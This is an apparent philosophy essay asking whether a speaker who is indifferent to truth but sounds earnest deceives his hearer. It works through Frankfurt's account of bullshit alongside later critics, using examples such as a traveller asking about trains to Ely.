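# Does an indifferent speaker who seems earnest deceive? Bullshit as misrepresentation of oneself

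## The case of the indifferent speaker who seems earnest

In philosophy, "bullshit" is a half-technical term for talk whose speaker does not care whether it is true. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word this sense in *On Bullshit* in 1986, and philosophers have argued about his account ever since. Frankfurt claimed that the bullshitter is indifferent to truth, and that he always tries to deceive his hearers about his "enterprise", meaning his purpose in speaking, such as to inform, impress or sell. He may not be trying to deceive them about the facts. Both claims fit the usual examples, such as a salesman's patter, but a duller example shows how one might hold without the other.

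A traveller on a station platform asks whether the next train stops at Ely. Suppose he could have asked any of four people, and each would have answered "Yes, it does" in the same plain voice. Dee has checked and wants him to know. Ann believes the train does not stop there and wants to mislead him. Ben neither knows nor cares where it stops, but wants to pass for a seasoned traveller. Cal neither knows nor cares either. He answers because he was asked, and gives no thought to how he comes across.

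Ann is a liar. Ben is a hidden-agenda bullshitter because he speaks for a purpose other than informing and conceals it. Cal has no such purpose to conceal, so he is a plain indifferent speaker. Yet the traveller comes away from Cal believing much the same thing that Ben worked to make him believe, that he has just spoken to somebody who knew. Does Cal deceive him?

The answer matters for Frankfurt's account because Cal is about as indifferent to truth as a person can be. If indifference is enough to make someone a bullshitter, and every bullshitter tries to deceive, then Cal tries to deceive. But it is hard to say where in his idle "Yes, it does" the attempt lies. Perhaps Cal does try to deceive, in some way that needs no plan. Perhaps he isn't a bullshitter, because indifference isn't enough to make him one. Or perhaps Frankfurt was wrong that bullshit always involves an attempt to deceive.

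A speaker can have a belief about what he says and still be indifferent to whether it is true. Cal might have half-noticed the departures board on his way in and formed a vague belief that the train stops at Ely. He would still be indifferent if that belief played no part in his answer and he would have said yes regardless. Quassim Cassam gives a real example in *When is bullshit real bullshit?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026). Donald Trump used to tell guests at Mar-a-Lago that Walt Disney had made the tiles in one of the bedrooms, and when his butler protested that this was untrue, Trump laughed and said "Who cares?" Cassam points out that even if Disney did make the tiles, the remark shows that Trump was indifferent to whether he had.

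A speaker seems earnest when he speaks as people do when they are trying to say what is true, whether or not he is trying. Cal does not wink or shrug. If he had said "No idea, let's say yes", he would have been just as indifferent, but nobody would suspect him of deceiving anyone. Nobody would suspect deception in what Frankfurt calls a bull session either, because when friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex in one, everyone understands that the speakers may not mean them.

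### Asserting, lying, deceiving, insinuating

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contains most of the vocabulary needed to discuss this question.

To assert something is, roughly, to state it and put it forward as true. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition. On Andreas Stokke's account, which Mahon reports, a speaker asserts something when he says it and thereby proposes that it become common ground, which is what everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes. All four people on the platform make assertions in this sense, since each offers the traveller a claim to rely on. An actor who speaks the same line in a play set at a railway station also makes a statement, but he does not ask the audience to accept anything about trains to Ely.

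An assertion is sincere when the speaker believes it. Dee is sincere, and would be even if the railway had changed the timetable an hour earlier. Ann is insincere because she believes the opposite of what she says. Ben and Cal are harder to classify because they say that the train stops at Ely but believe neither that it does nor that it runs straight through.

Mahon splits the traditional definition of lying into four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it is true. Ann meets all four. Ben and Cal don't believe their statements are false, so neither lies on this definition.

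Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie. Mahon's example comes from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but says he is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta has lied, though what he said was true. Ann has also lied even if the train does stop at Ely. A lie doesn't have to succeed either, so Ann has still lied if the traveller distrusts her face and goes to look at the board.

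Don Fallis notes in *Lying and Deception* (2010) that several philosophers reject the traditional definition, denying that lying requires an intention to deceive. They have in mind bald-faced lies, which the speaker does not try to hide, as when a student tells the dean "I did not cheat" although both know that she did.

Unlike lying, deceiving has to work. "Deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade", and means to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief. Ann deceives the traveller about the train only if he believes her and the train does not stop. A person can also deceive without words. In Kant's example, which Mahon repeats, a man packs a bag as though for a journey in order to catch a thief.

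People also cause false beliefs without meaning to. Mahon imagines Steffi, who tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis, so she misleads him unintentionally. Dee would also mislead unintentionally if she had read last month's timetable. Some philosophers say that Steffi deceives Paul, but many insist that deceiving is always intentional. The stricter usage is better for thinking about Cal, because on the looser one anyone who causes a false belief has deceived, whatever they intended, and the question about Cal becomes trivial.

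Cal has no belief about the train, so he cannot be passing off as true something he thinks false, but he may still be deceiving the traveller. Suppose Michael has no belief about whether a certain bridge is safe. He convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is in fact dangerous. Bas van Fraassen, who devised the case, counts this as deception. Thomas Carson accordingly proposed that a deceiver need not believe the claim false, so long as he intentionally gets someone to believe it, it is false, and he does not himself believe it true. Mahon does not find the case a compelling objection to requiring that a deceiver believe the claim false. If Carson is right, though, Ben and Cal are not cleared of deception just because they have no opinion about Ely. It would depend on whether either of them meant the traveller to believe something.

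A speaker can also insinuate a claim without stating it. Regan Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, describes a television commercial for a weight-loss pill that no one has shown to be safe or effective. The commercial never states that scientists have vetted the pill, but viewers come away thinking that they have. Even a true statement can insinuate something false. In an example from Mahon's survey, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. Ben's answer on the platform is somewhat similar, because he wants to leave an impression about his own experience of railways but says nothing about it.

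### What the traveller may get wrong about the speaker

A false answer about a train can give the traveller false beliefs about both the train and the person who answered. Frankfurt gives the example of a man who lies about how much money he has in his pocket. If the lie succeeds, the victim is wrong about the money and also wrongly supposes that the liar believes what he said. The liar never stated that he believed it, but he gave his victim a reasonable basis for thinking so.

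But "the speaker's mind" covers several things. A traveller who hears a plain "Yes, it does" will normally suppose that the speaker believes it, that he has grounds for it, such as having read the timetable, and that he is answering in order to tell the traveller how things are. The traveller can be wrong about some of these and right about others. If the speaker firmly believes that every train on the line stops at Ely and wants very much to help, but has only a feeling to go on, the traveller is wrong only about the grounds. If the speaker has checked the timetable and believes what he read, but answers purely to be admired, the traveller is wrong only about the purpose.

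Writers on bullshit do not always have the same fault in mind. When Frankfurt says that the bullshitter deceives people about his enterprise, he is talking about the speaker's purpose. Cassam considers the possibility that Boris Johnson believed his claim, made in the 2019 British election campaign, that a Brexit deal was "oven ready". The charge of bullshitting would then have to rest on Johnson's lacking adequate evidence and knowing it, so the fault would lie in his grounds for the claim.

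| Speaker | Believes the train stops | Has grounds for saying so | Is trying to inform | What the speaker wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | Yes | Yes | Yes | That the traveller should know |
| Ann | No, believes the opposite | No | No | That the traveller should be wrong about the train |
| Ben | No belief | No | No | To pass for a seasoned traveller |
| Cal | No belief | No | No | Nothing beyond giving an answer |

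The traveller cannot tell any of this from the answer, so he assumes that whoever he asked is like Dee. Ben and Cal differ only in the last column. Both leave him with the same mistakes about belief, grounds and purpose, and Ben also misleads him about how much Ben travels.

Cal's entry under "trying to inform" is the least certain in the table. He is not trying to get the answer right, so it would be odd to say he is trying to tell the traveller how things are. But unlike Ben, he is not using the appearance of informing to do something else. If the traveller is later carried past Ely, he might well complain to either man that he spoke as if he knew, and this would be true of both. Whether that complaint amounts to an accusation of deceit depends on what intention deceiving requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

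### From humbug to the anniversary edition

Frankfurt started from the work of Max Black, a Cornell philosopher who had become interested in humbug. The Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Humbug* (1982) reported a lecture Black gave on the subject at Dartmouth College that spring. People often use "humbug", like "balderdash", to dismiss the content of a remark, but Black wanted to reserve the word for remarks that also call for comment on the speaker's stance. He defined it as a deceptive misrepresentation, typically pretentious, that is similar to lying but distinct from it. In one of his examples, which resembles the scene at the station, a stranger asks, "Do you know the way to the campus?" and the other person says only "Yes". The answer may be true, but Black thought communication would become impossible if people habitually replied this way.

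Black also recommended testing for humbug by asking the speaker "Do you really believe that?", a test he adapted from George Bernard Shaw. The question would be awkward for Ann and Ben, who each have an impression to protect. Cal could reply "No idea, really" without spoiling any plan.

Black developed the lecture's subject into the title essay of *The prevalence of humbug, and other essays* (1983). A library catalogue gives that date for the book, but Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025) dates Black's definition to 1985, the year before Frankfurt's essay appeared. Frankfurt discussed the definition phrase by phrase and concluded that it came close to describing bullshit but did not identify what the bullshitter misrepresents.

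Frankfurt had written the essay for a group of faculty who met monthly at Yale, where he taught from 1976 to 1989, according to Princeton University's obituary, *Harry Frankfurt, renowned moral philosopher* (2023). The literary journal *Raritan* printed it in 1986, and Frankfurt included it in a collection of his essays two years later. The New Yorker reported that photocopies "passed from fan to fan". In 2005 Princeton University Press published it as a very small book, which reached number one on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Inside Higher Ed's *A Critique of Pure BS* counted only two or three tiny changes to the text. Bernard Prusak (2025), in *The Ethics of Deception*, puts sales at more than a million copies.

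The anniversary edition, which Princeton University Press published in August 2025, includes a 2002 postscript in which Frankfurt answers the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen thought Frankfurt had focused too much on the speaker and too little on what the speaker produces, and he described another kind of bullshit, prose so unclear that nobody could make it clear. Frankfurt agreed that such prose exists but thought it much less dangerous. Such prose has little bearing on Cal, whose answer is clear.

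The new edition prompted reappraisals. In November 2025 the journal Zeal published a forum on the essay, with papers by Reitsma, by Stokke and Fallis, and by Rachel Robison-Greene. Prusak, who introduced it, called Frankfurt's account about as settled as scholarship gets. He titled the forum "The Ethics of Deception," which treats bullshit as a kind of deception from the start. Reitsma thinks much less is settled. He observes that scholars still dispute what Frankfurt's definition of bullshitting is, and he recalls a journalist who in 2005 tried so long and fruitlessly to work it out that he began to suspect the book was itself bullshit.

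## Frankfurt's view that the bullshitter deceives about what he is doing

Readers disagree about Frankfurt's definition of bullshit partly because he never sets it out in one place. He develops it by correcting Black's account of humbug, and along the way he gives more than one answer to what makes something bullshit. His claim that the bullshitter always tries to deceive comes late, some pages after he calls indifference the essence of bullshit.

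### Correcting Black

Black defined humbug as "deceptive misrepresentation, short of lying, especially by pretentious word or ...". Frankfurt assumes for the sake of argument that humbug and bullshit differ only in politeness, and examines the definition phrase by phrase.

Black's phrase "deceptive misrepresentation" looks redundant, but Frankfurt supposes that Black wanted to rule out accidents, so that humbug has to be deliberate. Nobody can then identify humbug from the words alone, because, like lying, it depends on the speaker's state of mind. This makes it harder to accuse Cal of humbug, because he never set out to give the traveller the wrong impression of himself that his answer gives.

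Frankfurt thinks people often talk bullshit because they want to seem grand, but he does not count pretentiousness as part of what bullshit is. The phrase "short of lying" puzzles him more. It suggests a scale on which a speaker passes through humbug before reaching lying, and he cannot at first see what the scale would measure.

In Frankfurt's example, a man lies about the money in his pocket, and his victim is "twice deceived", about the money and about the man's mind. Only the claim about the money is a lie, because the man never says what he believes. Frankfurt thinks that anyone who deliberately misrepresents something also misrepresents his own mind, since he must pass himself off as believing what he conveys. But a person can misrepresent only his mind, for instance by faking a feeling. A lie that happens to be true has a similar result. If Ann tells a traveller that the train stops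 at Ely, thinking that it doesn't, and it does, the traveller is wrong only about what Ann thinks.

A liar usually creates a false impression of his own mind as a by-product of lying. Frankfurt takes Black to be describing speech whose whole purpose is to create that impression. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who speaks about "our great and blessed country" and the divine guidance its founders enjoyed. The orator would be lying only if he wanted his audience to believe things that he himself thought false, but he does not much care what they believe about the founders. He wants them to think of him as a patriot who has deep feelings about his country's origins and mission, is proud of its history, and is humble before God.

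Frankfurt acknowledges that Black's account fits the orator well, but calls it "significantly off the mark" about both how bullshit falls short of lying and how bullshitters misrepresent themselves. He gives no reasons there, so the reader has to gather them from the rest of the essay. Kotzee (2019), in *Bullshit Assertion*, traces the disagreement to concern for truth. The orator may choose his words with great care, but he takes no care over whether they are true, and Black's definition leaves this out.

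Misrepresenting one's thoughts and feelings also cannot be what distinguishes the bullshitter, because liars do it too, and an orator can bullshit without doing it. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, imagine an orator who tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree in order to look patriotic, and who would tell it for that reason whether or not she believed it. She may also be a patriot, in which case the impression she gives of her love of country is accurate. Black could still say that she misrepresents her attitude to the truth of the story, but then the case for calling her a bullshitter rests entirely on that attitude, and his definition should have mentioned it.

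### A fake can be a perfect copy

Frankfurt next argues that bullshit need not be false. The *Oxford English Dictionary* illustrates the verb with lines by Ezra Pound in which a speaker demands the names of the books of the Bible and adds "don't bullshit ME". The speaker suspects the other man of claiming knowledge he does not have, and is calling his bluff. Frankfurt therefore places bullshitting closer to bluffing than to lying, since lying is a matter of falsity and bluffing is a matter of fakery. A fake can be as good as the real thing in every respect except being genuine. He writes that the problem with a counterfeit is "how it was made". Ben's "Yes, it does" may be true, and it is word for word what Dee would have said, but Ben made his answer up, while Dee got hers by checking.

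Cal also made up his answer, so it seems as counterfeit as Ben's. But a wrong origin is not enough for counterfeiting. If a film's props department prints perfect banknotes, nobody has been cheated until someone tries to spend one. Ben does try to pass his answer off as genuine. Cal is more like a man who finds a note on the studio floor and hands it to a shopkeeper without wondering whether it is real. The shopkeeper loses just as much, but it isn't obvious that the man was passing a forgery. The comparison with counterfeits explains how a true answer can be bullshit, but it doesn't settle whether a bullshitter has to be passing something off.

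Another of the dictionary's quotations suggests that he does. In Eric Ambler's novel *Dirty Story*, a father advises his son, "Never tell a lie when you can bullshit your way through." Frankfurt observes that bullshitting one's way through something is a programme of producing as much bullshit as the situation requires. A liar has to fit one falsehood in among the truths around it, but the bullshitter has more freedom because he will "fake the context as well" if he needs to. This describes Ben, who would add a remark about the old timetable if the traveller looked doubtful. Cal would probably shrug, because he has nothing to bullshit his way through.

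### What the liar hides and what the bullshitter hides

Frankfurt thinks that what the bullshitter "does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise". The bullshitter only appears to be taking part in the enterprise of describing reality. He may not deceive us about the facts, or about what he takes the facts to be, and he may not even intend to. Frankfurt also uses "enterprise" for activities other than talk. Soldiers, for example, use "bull" for polishing and parading that has little to do with the real purpose of the enterprise that demands it.

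Frankfurt says the liar and the bullshitter both falsely represent themselves as trying to communicate the truth, and neither can succeed unless we believe that they are. The liar hides that he is trying to lead us away from the truth by getting us to believe something he thinks is false. The bullshitter hides that the truth or falsity of his statements is "of no central interest to him". He is trying neither to report the truth nor to conceal it. So Ann has to hide that she is sending the traveller the wrong way, while Ben has to hide that he doesn't know where his directions lead and doesn't care.

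However, a speaker who hides his enterprise could be hiding his indifference to whether what he says is true, or the purpose he has instead, such as looking patriotic or making a sale. Frankfurt says the bullshitter hides his indifference, but much of the surrounding text suggests a hidden purpose. The bullshitter is "trying to get away with something". His speech is not "anarchically impulsive", because a motive controls it, and he picks out his statements or makes them up "to suit his purpose".

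Commentators differ on whether to emphasize the bullshitter's indifference to truth or his further aim. According to *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024), Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care about the truth of what he asserts and tries to deceive us by hiding that indifference. A reviewer of *On Bullshit* in The New Republic understood Frankfurt similarly and concluded that the bullshitter is a liar after all, "at the meta-level", because he has to hide his indifference. Kotzee, in *Our Vision and our Mission*, emphasizes the speaker's further aim, describing the bullshitter as "very concerned with how he is thought of by the listener".

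Mukerji (2018), in *What is Fake News?*, splits Frankfurt's account into two conditions, that the speaker is indifferent to truth and that he hides this indifference. But he also writes of the speaker hiding his "actual motives". For fake news, it hardly matters whether the speaker hides his indifference or his motives. Mukerji cites a BBC interview with a young man in the Macedonian town of Veles, where many of the fake stories about the 2016 American election originated, who said that the town's teenagers did not care how Americans voted and were happy to be making money for clothes and drinks. A reader who learned either fact about the publishers would have stopped trusting the stories.

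Sometimes a speaker hides his indifference to the truth but not his purpose. Suppose a carpet salesman tells a customer that the wool is Welsh, without caring whether it is. The customer knows he is trying to sell carpet, but not that he would say the same of any carpet in the shop. Sales patter like this is a standard example of bullshit, so bullshit can't require a hidden purpose. If it requires hidden indifference instead, the salesman still counts as a bullshitter. This is a reason to take Frankfurt's sentence about what the bullshitter hides literally.

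Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, reports a slightly different summary by Stokke, on which Frankfurt's bullshitter intends to deceive her audience into thinking that she is not bullshitting. This would be circular as a definition, because we would have to know what bullshitting was before we could know what she was hiding. Fisher gives a clearer example, in which a politician visiting a town says that its people make it the wonderful place it is. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and he doesn't care whether anyone believes it, but he needs them to think he is sincere and so has to hide that he isn't.

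Ben fits both readings. He hides both his indifference about Ely and his wish to pass for a seasoned traveller. Cal has no further purpose, so he cannot be hiding one. At most he hides his indifference, and even this depends on what counts as hiding. The traveller doesn't know that Cal doesn't care, and would certainly like to know. But people don't know many things about strangers that the strangers have never tried to hide.

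Frankfurt describes what the bullshitter does in two different ways. He writes that the bullshitter "misrepresents what he is up to", and perhaps Cal does this simply by answering in the voice of someone who knows. He also writes that the bullshitter attempts to deceive us, and it is hard to see how anyone could attempt that without intending it. Frankfurt treats the two descriptions as equivalent, which they are for the orator and the adman.

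Cal may have hidden his indifference by leaving something out, but he didn't do so on purpose. Mukerji thinks that a publisher who purposely leaves a disclaimer off his website is arguably deceiving his readers, even if he does nothing else to mislead them. Cal also left out a disclaimer, the words "no idea", but only because adding it never crossed his mind. Frankfurt remarks in a footnote that if insincerity were essential to bull, nobody could produce bull inadvertently, since "it hardly seems possible to be inadvertently insincere". If it is also impossible to misrepresent one's enterprise inadvertently, Cal is not a bullshitter on the 1986 account, even though he is indifferent.

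### The argument from the bull session

The bull session is the best reason to keep the requirement of pretence, even though that result may seem perverse and dropping the requirement would easily avoid it. In a bull session, friends try out opinions to hear how they sound and see how the others react. Frankfurt says that the participants suspend the usual assumptions about the connection between what people say and what they believe. Their talk resembles bullshit because it is "in some degree unconstrained by a concern with truth", but differs from it in that nobody pretends the usual connection holds.

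If indifference were enough for bullshit, every bull session would consist largely of bullshit, and a man who told his friends that marriage was a mistake, just to hear himself say it, would be doing what Ben does to the traveller. In *Different Kinds and Aspects of Bullshit*, Maes and Schaubroeck conclude from Frankfurt's treatment of bull sessions that his account requires pretence as well as indifference.

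Satire provides a parallel. In May 2015 The Onion reported that FIFA, football's governing body, had announced a World Cup in the United States, only a year after the previous one, and that it had already started. Mukerji assumes that the satirists were as indifferent to the facts as any publisher of fake news, but says they differed in not hiding their indifference. Without a condition about hiding it, he would have to put The Onion in the same class as the websites that accused Hillary Clinton of trafficking children from a pizzeria.

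Reitsma compares bull sessions with poker, where everyone has agreed to put up with bluffing. The comparison is useful, although a poker player who bluffs, unlike someone in a bull session, is trying to deceive the others about her cards. She does not deceive them about what she is doing, because they all know that she is playing to win and may be bluffing. Frankfurt's bullshitter, by contrast, may not be trying to influence what we believe about the subject under discussion, but he does need us to be wrong about what he is doing.

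Maes and Schaubroeck do not accept that bull sessions are free of bullshit. They point out that participants who were asked what they were doing could naturally answer, "We are just talking bullshit." Frankfurt himself suspects that "bull session" is a cleaned-up form of "bullshit session". This is fair evidence of how people use the word, but it is weaker as an objection to Frankfurt, who warns at the start that people use the word loosely and that any exact definition will be somewhat arbitrary. Whatever we call it, Ben does seem to do something that the friends do not. The traveller could complain that Ben had been bullshitting him, but a man who made the same complaint after a bull session would have misunderstood what the group was doing.

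The bull session gives us a reason to think that bullshit needs something besides indifference, but it does not show that the extra thing is an intention to deceive. It differs from Ben's answer both because the speakers are not trying to seem earnest and because the hearers do not take them to be. Cal is not trying to seem earnest either, but the traveller takes him to be. The extra thing might instead be that the speaker is talking to someone who relies on him for the truth. The friends are also only partly indifferent, as the phrase "in some degree" indicates. A man who tries out an opinion on marriage may care quite a lot about whether it is right.

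### "Of the essence" and "indispensably distinctive"

While discussing a remark that Fania Pascal made to Wittgenstein about feeling like a run-over dog, Frankfurt says he regards "indifference to how things really are" as "of the essence of bullshit". A few pages later he says that the essence of bullshit is being phony. Then, in the enterprise passage, he calls misrepresenting what one is up to the bullshitter's "only indispensably distinctive characteristic". But if misrepresentation is the only thing a bullshitter must do, it seems that he need not be indifferent.

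These remarks can be made consistent if the bullshitter hides his indifference to truth. Mukerji notes that a person cannot hide an indifference he does not have, so concealed indifference includes both of the things that Frankfurt called essential or indispensable. It would also explain what is phony about bullshit. A hidden purpose could not replace it, because people often hide their purposes while caring about the truth. For example, a man who studies the timetable so that he can impress strangers with correct answers has a hidden purpose but is not a bullshitter.

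The drawback of this solution is that it makes indifference only half of the essence of bullshit, while Frankfurt often writes as if it were the whole. When he explains why there is so much bullshit, he says that it is "unavoidable" whenever circumstances require people to talk without knowing what they are talking about. One of his examples is the citizen who believes that living in a democracy obliges him to have opinions about everything. Such a citizen may be open about where his opinions come from. Reitsma thinks that no reader can fit everything in the essay into a unified account, and he proposes cutting something out to make the account coherent.

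Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, reported that Frankfurt's proposal about the "essence" of bullshit worked badly for the academic kind that interested Cohen. Frankfurt replied in 2002 that the "defining feature" of the kind he had been writing about was "a lack of concern with truth", or indifference to how things really are. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quote this restatement of his definition as evidence that his requirement is mostly negative. The negative part is that the speaker lacks a concern for truth. The enterprise passage adds a positive part, that the speaker intends to deceive his audience about what he is doing, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater doubt is needed.

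The restatement may be less of a change of mind than it seems. Cohen had asked whether bullshit must come from a particular state of mind or whether a text can be bullshit whatever its author was thinking. To answer him, Frankfurt had to say which state of mind he meant, and he had no particular reason to discuss pretence again. He never withdrew the enterprise passage, and the anniversary edition includes both it and the reply.

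Another part of Frankfurt's reply, which Stokke and Fallis quote, is harder to explain away. He presumes that advertisers generally decide what to say "without caring what the truth is". "Therefore," he continues, "what they say in their advertisements is bullshit", and he allows that some of it may be lies as well. He infers bullshit from indifference alone, without asking whether the advertisers are pretending to care. The same inference would make Cal's answer bullshit because of his state of mind, whether or not he was hiding anything from the traveller.

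## The view that indifference is enough and no deception is needed

If Cal's answer is bullshit simply because he doesn't care whether it is true, then bullshit does not require deception, and Frankfurt was wrong to say that the bullshitter necessarily attempts it. Several philosophers have reached this conclusion for different reasons. Some keep Frankfurt's idea that the bullshitter is indifferent to truth but drop the requirement that he pretend. Others think the bullshitter instead neglects his audience, his evidence or his responsibility for what he says.

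### Hard and soft bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater define bullshit in general as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead his audience about his agenda, and soft bullshit otherwise. Ben's answer is hard bullshit and Cal's is soft. They drew the distinction to ask which kind chatbots produce, but it applies equally well to people.

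The general category is useful because we can often tell that someone doesn't care whether he is right even when we don't know what else he wants. A traveller who learned that neither Ben nor Cal knew anything about the train could accuse both of bullshitting, even if he knew nothing of Ben's ambitions. Hicks, Humphries and Slater have some trouble sorting cases. They first say that a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading is not trying to deceive, and later call him a hard bullshitter. Presumably they mean that he is trying to deceive people only about what he is doing, not about the subject of his essay.

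Hicks, Humphries and Slater's best argument for including soft bullshit starts from Frankfurt's objection to bullshit. He told Cohen in 2002 that indifference to truth is "extremely dangerous", because civilised life depends on respect for the difference between true and false. Hicks, Humphries and Slater compare a bullshitter who wants us to think he is in the business of telling the truth with someone who "just talks for the sake of talking". The danger seems to be the same in both cases. If anything, Cal is the worse case. Frankfurt worried that people who bullshit too much may lose the habit of attending to how things are, but he allowed that a bullshitter still watches the facts when they affect whether he will get away with what he says. Ben has to watch them a little, since he would look foolish if he named a station on another line, but Cal has no reason to watch them at all.

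This shows that Cal has the fault that worried Frankfurt, but not quite that he is a bullshitter, because two people can share a fault without doing the same thing. So Hicks, Humphries and Slater also need examples that we would already call bullshit and that involve no deception.

Frankfurt regards advertising as a source of "indisputable and classic paradigms" of bullshit, and in his reply to Cohen he discussed Marlboro advertisements suggesting that smokers are as brave as cowboys. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who use advertising as one of their examples, doubt that the advertisers were pretending to believe this, since people expect advertisers to say such things. The company gets what it wants if smokers think of cowboys when they see the packet, whether or not anyone believes the advertisements.

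The example is less helpful than it looks. A picture of a cowboy with a cigarette hardly asserts anything, and where advertisers do make definite claims, customers may know that the company wants their money without knowing that it made the claim up. If everybody does discount what advertisers say, advertising starts to resemble a bull session, which Frankfurt did not count as bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater notice the resemblance in a footnote but do not say why advertising should count as bullshit if bull sessions do not.

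Jokes are a different problem for the definition, because it covers "any utterance". Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* points out that a person who tells a joke about a horse walking into a bar neither knows nor cares whether one ever did. It infers that bullshit must conceal its disregard for the truth, since jokes don't. But a simpler way to exclude jokes is to require that the speaker assert something, because a joker, unlike Cal, does not offer what he says for anyone to rely on. Cal would still be a bullshitter under this narrower definition, which does not mention concealment.

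*What's Wrong with Bullshit* offers a harder case. Bob has a medical condition that gives him very good days and very bad ones. People worry and keep asking how he is, and he is so tired of this that he always answers "fine" without much thought. The paper denies that Bob is bullshitting and uses him against a definition proposed by Stokke and Fallis. He is also a problem for anyone who thinks indifference is enough, because he seems about as indifferent as Cal and sounds about as earnest. Bob's friends really want to know how he is, so it is hard to dismiss "fine" as only a greeting. A defender of soft bullshit would probably do better to accept that Bob is bullshitting them, in a mild and forgivable way. That is not absurd, since a friend who found out might well say "Don't give me that." But the example shows that people's intuitions about plain indifferent speakers differ.

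### Pascal's run-over dog

The other main example is Frankfurt's own. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, had just had her tonsils out and was feeling sorry for herself in a nursing home when he called. She croaked that she felt just like a dog that had been run over. By her account, he was disgusted and replied, "You don't know what a dog that has been run over feels like."

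Frankfurt doubts that Pascal's exchange with Wittgenstein happened quite as she tells it, and suggests that Wittgenstein may have been making a joke that misfired. He takes the story at face value for the sake of argument. Pascal was not lying, because she did feel bad. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein was annoyed because she described her feeling much more specifically than she had any basis for and was "not even trying" to get it right. Frankfurt bases his claim that indifference is the essence of bullshit on this supposed fault. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that it "stretches credulity" to think Pascal meant to deceive Wittgenstein about how much she knew about dogs. If she was bullshitting, a person can bullshit without trying to deceive anyone.

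A defender of Frankfurt can answer that Pascal wasn't bullshitting. Frankfurt says only that Wittgenstein took her remark as a serious description of how she felt, "whether justifiably or not", and calls Wittgenstein's reaction "absurdly intolerant". Kenyon and Saul, in *Bald-Faced Bullshit and Authoritarian Political Speech*, also say that Wittgenstein would have been wrong to think she was bullshitting. Kenny Easwaran observes that audiences often call something bullshit because they reasonably believe that its author didn't care about the truth, even when he did. Wittgenstein's belief was not very reasonable, but he too judged Pascal by a state of mind he had wrongly attributed to her.

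This answer seems right about Pascal. Only someone as literal as Wittgenstein is in her story would think she was claiming to know how dogs feel. She was using a figure of speech, like a man who says he could eat a horse, and neither of them is bullshitting. So Hicks, Humphries and Slater cannot use her as an example of a soft bullshitter.

But the answer does not rescue the requirement of deception. Wittgenstein thought Pascal was speaking as if she were describing something without trying to describe it correctly, and he didn't accuse her of hiding this from him. Suppose a doctor asks a patient whether his pain is sharp or dull, and the patient says "sharp" because it was the first option. The doctor takes this as a report, and unlike Wittgenstein she is right to. Wittgenstein's complaint would be fair against this patient, even if the patient had never thought about how the doctor would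 take his answer. The patient's state of mind is the one Frankfurt found in the anecdote and called the essence of bullshit, so a person can have it without trying to deceive. Cal has it too, though Pascal did not.

### Carson's careful bullshitters

In 2016, Thomas Carson offered counterexamples to Frankfurt's claims that bullshit requires an intention to deceive, that it falls short of lying, and that its essence is a lack of concern with truth. The bullshitters in his examples are mostly people who have to answer a question they would rather avoid.

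*What's Wrong with Bullshit* quotes an example in which someone asks a politician whether she would nominate judges to the US Supreme Court who support *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion. She opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose voters who support the right to it. She says that there are many things to take into account, that the Court is "a central pillar of our blessed democracy", and that she would choose somebody with an outstanding legal mind and adequate experience who follows the Constitution as it is written. She is careful to say nothing false, because she doesn't want anyone to catch her out.

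This politician may hope that some viewers will think she has answered the question. But her reply would work nearly as well if every viewer saw that she was dodging it, so long as nobody could tell which way she leaned. She wants to keep voters ignorant of her position, and she can do that without giving them a false belief. If she is content with an obvious dodge, she is not trying to deceive anyone about what she is doing, yet her reply still sounds like a clear example of political bullshit.

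Kotzee takes a real example from the philosopher Jonathan Webber, a well-known interview on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard whether, as Home Secretary, he had threatened to overrule Derek Lewis, the head of the prison service. Howard replied that he had been entitled to express his views, that the prison governor at the centre of the dispute had not been suspended, and that he did not overrule Lewis. Paxman asked the same question twelve times and never got a yes or a no. Webber thinks that Howard was bullshitting by implication, since his true statement that he did not overrule Lewis suggested that he had not threatened to either. Howard's first answer might have fooled some viewers. By the twelfth, hardly anyone can have thought he was answering the question, and it is hard to believe he expected them to. If he was still bullshitting at that point, he had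 little hope of deceiving anybody about it.

Carson used a similar example in 2010, about a student who cannot answer an exam question. As Kotzee describes him, the student writes a careful answer on neighbouring topics, says only true things, and tries to give the impression that he is answering the question. This student intends to deceive the examiner, but the example is easy to change so that he doesn't. Suppose the rules give a few marks for anything true and vaguely relevant, and the student expects the examiner to see what he is doing. He would write the same pages, and most students would still say that he had bullshitted the exam.

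Not all of Carson's cases help to show that bullshit needs no deception. In another, an administrator at a university that is intolerant of atheists asks a lecturer whether his colleague is one. The lecturer knows that he is, but fears that a direct lie might come out. He says instead that as a boy the colleague always went to church and loved singing Christmas carols. He knows that this is false too, but nobody will check it. Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, objects that this isn't bullshit. The lecturer lies about his colleague's childhood and insinuates that his colleague is a believer. Whether or not Briciu is right about the label, the lecturer is plainly trying to deceive the administrator.

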